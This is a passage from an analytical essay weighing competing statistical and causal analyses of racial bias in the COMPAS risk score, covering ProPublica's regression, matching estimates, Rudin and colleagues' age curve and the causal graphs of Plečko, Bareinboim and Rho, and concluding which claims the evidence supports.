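Khademi and Honavar also report that their estimates would withstand a strong hidden factor. They say the full-matching result stays significant even if that factor makes one of two matched people's odds of being Black 5.5 times the other's. This is hard to reconcile with the estimated ratio of 1.87, because a hidden factor that almost determined the score could explain that ratio completely by shifting those odds by a factor of only about 1.87. Khademi and Honavar report even greater robustness for the two caliper methods, whose estimates were not significant to begin with. The sensitivity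 test therefore does little to rule out missing questionnaire answers as an explanation for the result.

### The shape of the age term

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica may have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race in its regression. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the risk score as a weighted sum in which each year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The program computes a raw score before converting it to the scale from 1 to 10. To check this description, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age.

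They looked at the lowest score at each age. If only the two age variables can lower a score, the lowest scores should belong to people who have no criminal record, no other risk factors, and a first arrest at their current age. Their scores should then show the effect of age alone. The lowest scores form a smooth curve that flattens with age, instead of the straight line in the guide:

| Age | Change in raw general score per year |
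|---|---|
| up to 33 | −0.056 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| over 50 | −0.021 |

ProPublica's regression groups age into three bands and treats everyone from 25 to 45 alike. The median age in these records is 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so both fall in that band. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the raw scores at these two ages differ by about 0.34 points. The regression's coefficient for race could include some of this difference.

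Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. These are the typical errors for the general score, measured as the root of the mean squared error:

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

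Since race hardly improves the predictions, they conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. But individual scores vary so much that even a sizeable difference between groups would improve a prediction only slightly. In the linear model, adding race lowers the mean squared error by about 0.0125. If half the defendants are Black and race is unrelated to the other inputs, leaving out a difference of d points between the groups adds d²/4 to the mean squared error. That makes d about 0.22 points, the same as the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33. The other three models give between 0.20 and 0.25. Race is in fact correlated with the other inputs, so the difference implied by the linear model is larger.

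The small improvement in prediction is therefore compatible with a racial difference that could matter to a defendant near a cut-off. Rudin and colleagues also repeated ProPublica's regression on data they had processed themselves and got a slightly larger coefficient for race, 0.521. But they kept ProPublica's age bands, so this result doesn't show how much of the coefficient would remain with a better age term.

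A rule that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else, has a false positive rate about 10 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. That difference is nearly half the gap in false positive rates for COMPAS in ProPublica's tables.

### The published replies

The *Harvard Data Science Review* printed several replies to Rudin and colleagues. In Northpointe's reply, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza said that the equation in the guide was a "clearly informal description" and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, as they had inferred. That seems a fair reading, though Northpointe did not publish the transformation.

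Northpointe's other objections were more damaging. Rudin and colleagues had found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the general score. Northpointe pointed out that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas the program counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship between criminal history and the score began to appear, so counting charges may partly explain their original finding. Northpointe also noted that their models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age.

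Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University argued for using convictions instead of arrests or charges. Rudin and colleagues agreed that convictions are the better measure for a risk score, but lacked complete data on them. Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University questioned their wider claim that a transparent formula makes bias easier to find. She argued that if the data do not represent the population properly, the resulting bias may be just as hard to detect in a simple model. Likewise, publishing the COMPAS formula would show how much weight an arrest has, but not whether the police would have arrested a white person for the same conduct.

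### Two causal graphs for the same scores

The regression, the matching and the age curve all concern the gap that remains after adjusting for recorded differences. Two other analyses divide the whole gap into direct, indirect and spurious effects, and they reach opposite conclusions because they assume different causal graphs.

Plečko and Bareinboim use the standard fairness model in *COMPAS Analysis*. Age and sex are confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the severity of the charge are mediators. They compare white defendants with all others and split three gaps between the groups into separate effects. The effects are rounded, so the rows do not add up exactly.

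| Percentage points | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrests | 1.5 (±1.8) | 4 (±0.8) | 3 (±1.4) | 8.6 |
| Medium or high scores | 5.5 (±1.75) | 7.5 (±1.2) | 3 (±1.5) | 16.9 |
| Medium or high scores among people with no new arrest | 6.8 (±2) | 5 (±1.3) | 3 (±2) | 14.2 |

The direct effect of race on scores is clearly positive, although its direct effect on new arrests could be zero. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe discriminated "purely based on race" and that there is a prima facie case under the Constitution's equal protection clause.

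Comparing scores with arrests is a good design because a missing variable that affects both equally cancels out. The direct effect is 4 points larger for scores than for arrests. If the margins of error are 95 percent intervals and the two errors are independent, this difference has a margin of about 2.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The cut-off is a more serious rival explanation. Plečko and Bareinboim count every score of 5 or more as high, and a cut-off can enlarge an effect even when the underlying score is accurate. The indirect effect is almost twice as large for scores as for arrests, though the spurious effect is the same. If the cut-off doubled the direct effect from 1.5 points to 3, with a margin of 3.6, a result of 5.5 would not be surprising. Plečko and Bareinboim could test this by replacing each score with the arrest rate of everyone who received it, then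 splitting the gap in those rates into direct, indirect and spurious effects.

The indirect and spurious parts in the third row are less reliable because prior offences also influence later arrests. Like the 5.5 points above, the direct part includes any influence race has through unrecorded answers.

Rho and colleagues did not choose their graph in advance. They ran the FCI algorithm on the records and then used background knowledge to settle what it left open. They also reduced every variable to two values:

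- race: Black or anyone else
- age: under 30 or older
- prior offences: up to two or more
- charge: misdemeanour or felony
- general risk score: up to 5 or higher

The resulting graph contains no causal path from race to the score. Race is linked to the other variables only by two-headed arrows, which stand for hidden common causes. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the whole gap counts as spurious. This means the reported 95 percent interval for the spurious effect, 23.5 to 27.7 points, is an estimate of the ordinary disparity, which was observed to be 25.4 points.

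Rho and colleagues describe the result as the increase in a person's chance of a high score "if" that person had been Black. This contradicts their own graph, in which changing someone's race doesn't change the score. Elsewhere, they say COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race, which does follow from the graph. They still consider the gap unfair, because a program might infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against Black defendants.

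The graph is hard to believe because it implies that race has no influence on anyone's criminal record, which rules out unequal policing from the start. By contrast, the example Rho and colleagues use to introduce their method has an arrow from race to prior criminal records, because a judge may be stricter with some defendants. The algorithm did not force them to drop that arrow. They say they permitted two-headed arrows wherever the algorithm's output was compatible with them. Their method can combine the results from several graphs, but they used only one for COMPAS. They acknowledge that a different algorithm or different definitions of the variables could change the graph.

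### Why the answers differ

The analyses differ in whom they compare, which score they explain and how they treat age:

| Analysis | Groups | Score | Age | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Black and white | general, 5 or more | three bands | odds 1.61 times as high |
| Khademi and Honavar | Black and white | violent file | matched | odds 1.29 to 2.08 times as high |
| Rudin and colleagues | all defendants | raw score | curve | prediction error 2 to 3% lower with race |
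| Plečko and Bareinboim | white and all others | general, 5 or more | confounder | 5.5 points direct, 7.5 indirect |
| Rho and colleagues | Black and all others | general, 6 or more | under 30 or older | no causal effect |

The gap in scores depends a lot on how defendants are grouped. ProPublica's file contains 1,064 defendants who are neither Black nor white. Of these, 27 percent had a medium or high score, compared with 35 percent of white defendants and 59 percent of Black defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim combine them with Black defendants, which reduces the gap from 24 percentage points to 17. Combining them with white defendants, as Rho and colleagues do, would raise it to 26 at the same cut-off.

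The direct effect probably changes as well. In ProPublica's regression, Hispanic defendants had 0.65 times the odds of a higher score that similar white defendants had. Comparing white defendants with everyone else therefore averages higher scores for Black defendants with lower scores for others, so the 5.5 points may understate the difference between Black and white defendants.

Coarse variables can have the opposite effect and make race look more important than it is. Rho and colleagues put defendants aged 18 and 29 in the same class, and did the same for defendants with 3 and 30 prior offences. If Black defendants within a class are younger or have longer records, race still helps to predict the score. An algorithm that searches for independences will then link race to the score, even if exact age and record would explain the connection. ProPublica's age bands can inflate its coefficient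 for race in the same way.

Whether the remaining association between race and the score counts as a direct effect or as confounding depends on the assumed causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim assume that no hidden factor connects race with the score once age and sex are fixed, so they count whatever the recorded mediators cannot explain as a direct effect. Rho and colleagues attribute all of it to hidden common causes. We cannot tell from the scores which interpretation is correct. Evidence from outside these files of unequal policing in the county would at least let us reject the idea that race had no influence on anybody's record.

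The missing questionnaire answers affect all five analyses. Suppose that 40 percent of white defendants and 60 percent of others with the same age, sex and record say they have trouble finding a well-paid job. If this answer raised the chance of a medium or high score by 27.5 percentage points, it would produce a difference of 0.2 × 27.5 = 5.5 points between the groups. This would equal the entire direct effect in Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis, even though the program never receives anyone's race. If the data included the answer, an analyst would call the effect indirect if race influences job prospects, and spurious if the two are only correlated.

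ProPublica's pairs of individual defendants have the same weakness. In one pair, a white man scored 1 and a Black defendant with a seemingly less serious record scored 6. ProPublica listed three drunk-driving offences and a battery for the white man, but Rudin and colleagues report in their reply to the commentaries that the clerk's database showed only two drunk-driving charges for him, both from the same day. They add that answers missing from the public file could explain such pairs innocently. But race may have influenced answers about work or drugs, so a court would still have to ask whether it did and whether those answers predict crime.

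### Which claims survive

The evidence supports ProPublica's claim that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar recorded histories. ProPublica's own regression, all four matching estimates and Plečko and Bareinboim's split show a difference in this direction, and the small improvements in Rudin and colleagues' predictions are compatible with it. The size of the difference is much less certain. The odds ratio of 1.61 comes from a model with crude age bands, and none of these researchers has reported how far it falls when the age curve replaces them.

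The evidence does not support the stronger claim that Northpointe discriminated purely on the basis of race. The records lack 22 of the 26 items behind the general score, and any of those could explain the remaining difference. Equal protection also requires proof of intent, and a direct effect in a causal graph cannot prove intent. Rudin and colleagues are right that ProPublica's regression does not show that the program uses race, or proxies for it other than age and criminal history, but their own results do not rule out such proxies.

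Race more plausibly influenced the scores indirectly, through criminal records, than directly. In ProPublica's regression, each prior offence multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by 1.31, and Plečko and Bareinboim attribute 7.5 points of the gap to offences and charges. The exact figure depends on their assumption that no hidden factor, such as the neighbourhood where someone grew up, links race to criminal records. But the influence would be zero only if race made no difference to whom the police arrest, whom prosecutors charge, or the circumstances that lead people to offend. Rho and colleagues assume this in their graph, so their analysis is not evidence for it.

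The claim that COMPAS widens the gap in arrests also holds, but only when the scores are split into two classes. The gap in medium and high scores is about twice the gap in new arrests, and Barenstein's correction barely changes this. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from the program's formula and how much from the cut-off.

Outsiders can't see the answers to some of these questions, but Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has access to the risk variables and the scoring process. COMPAS has remained in use outside Florida, and *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* examines how well it works at a jail in New Mexico. An agency with all the answers could recompute every score, changing one answer at a time. If race is not an input, its direct effect should be exactly zero. The agency could measure how much each answer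 adds to the racial gap, but would then have to find out why Black and white defendants give different answers.
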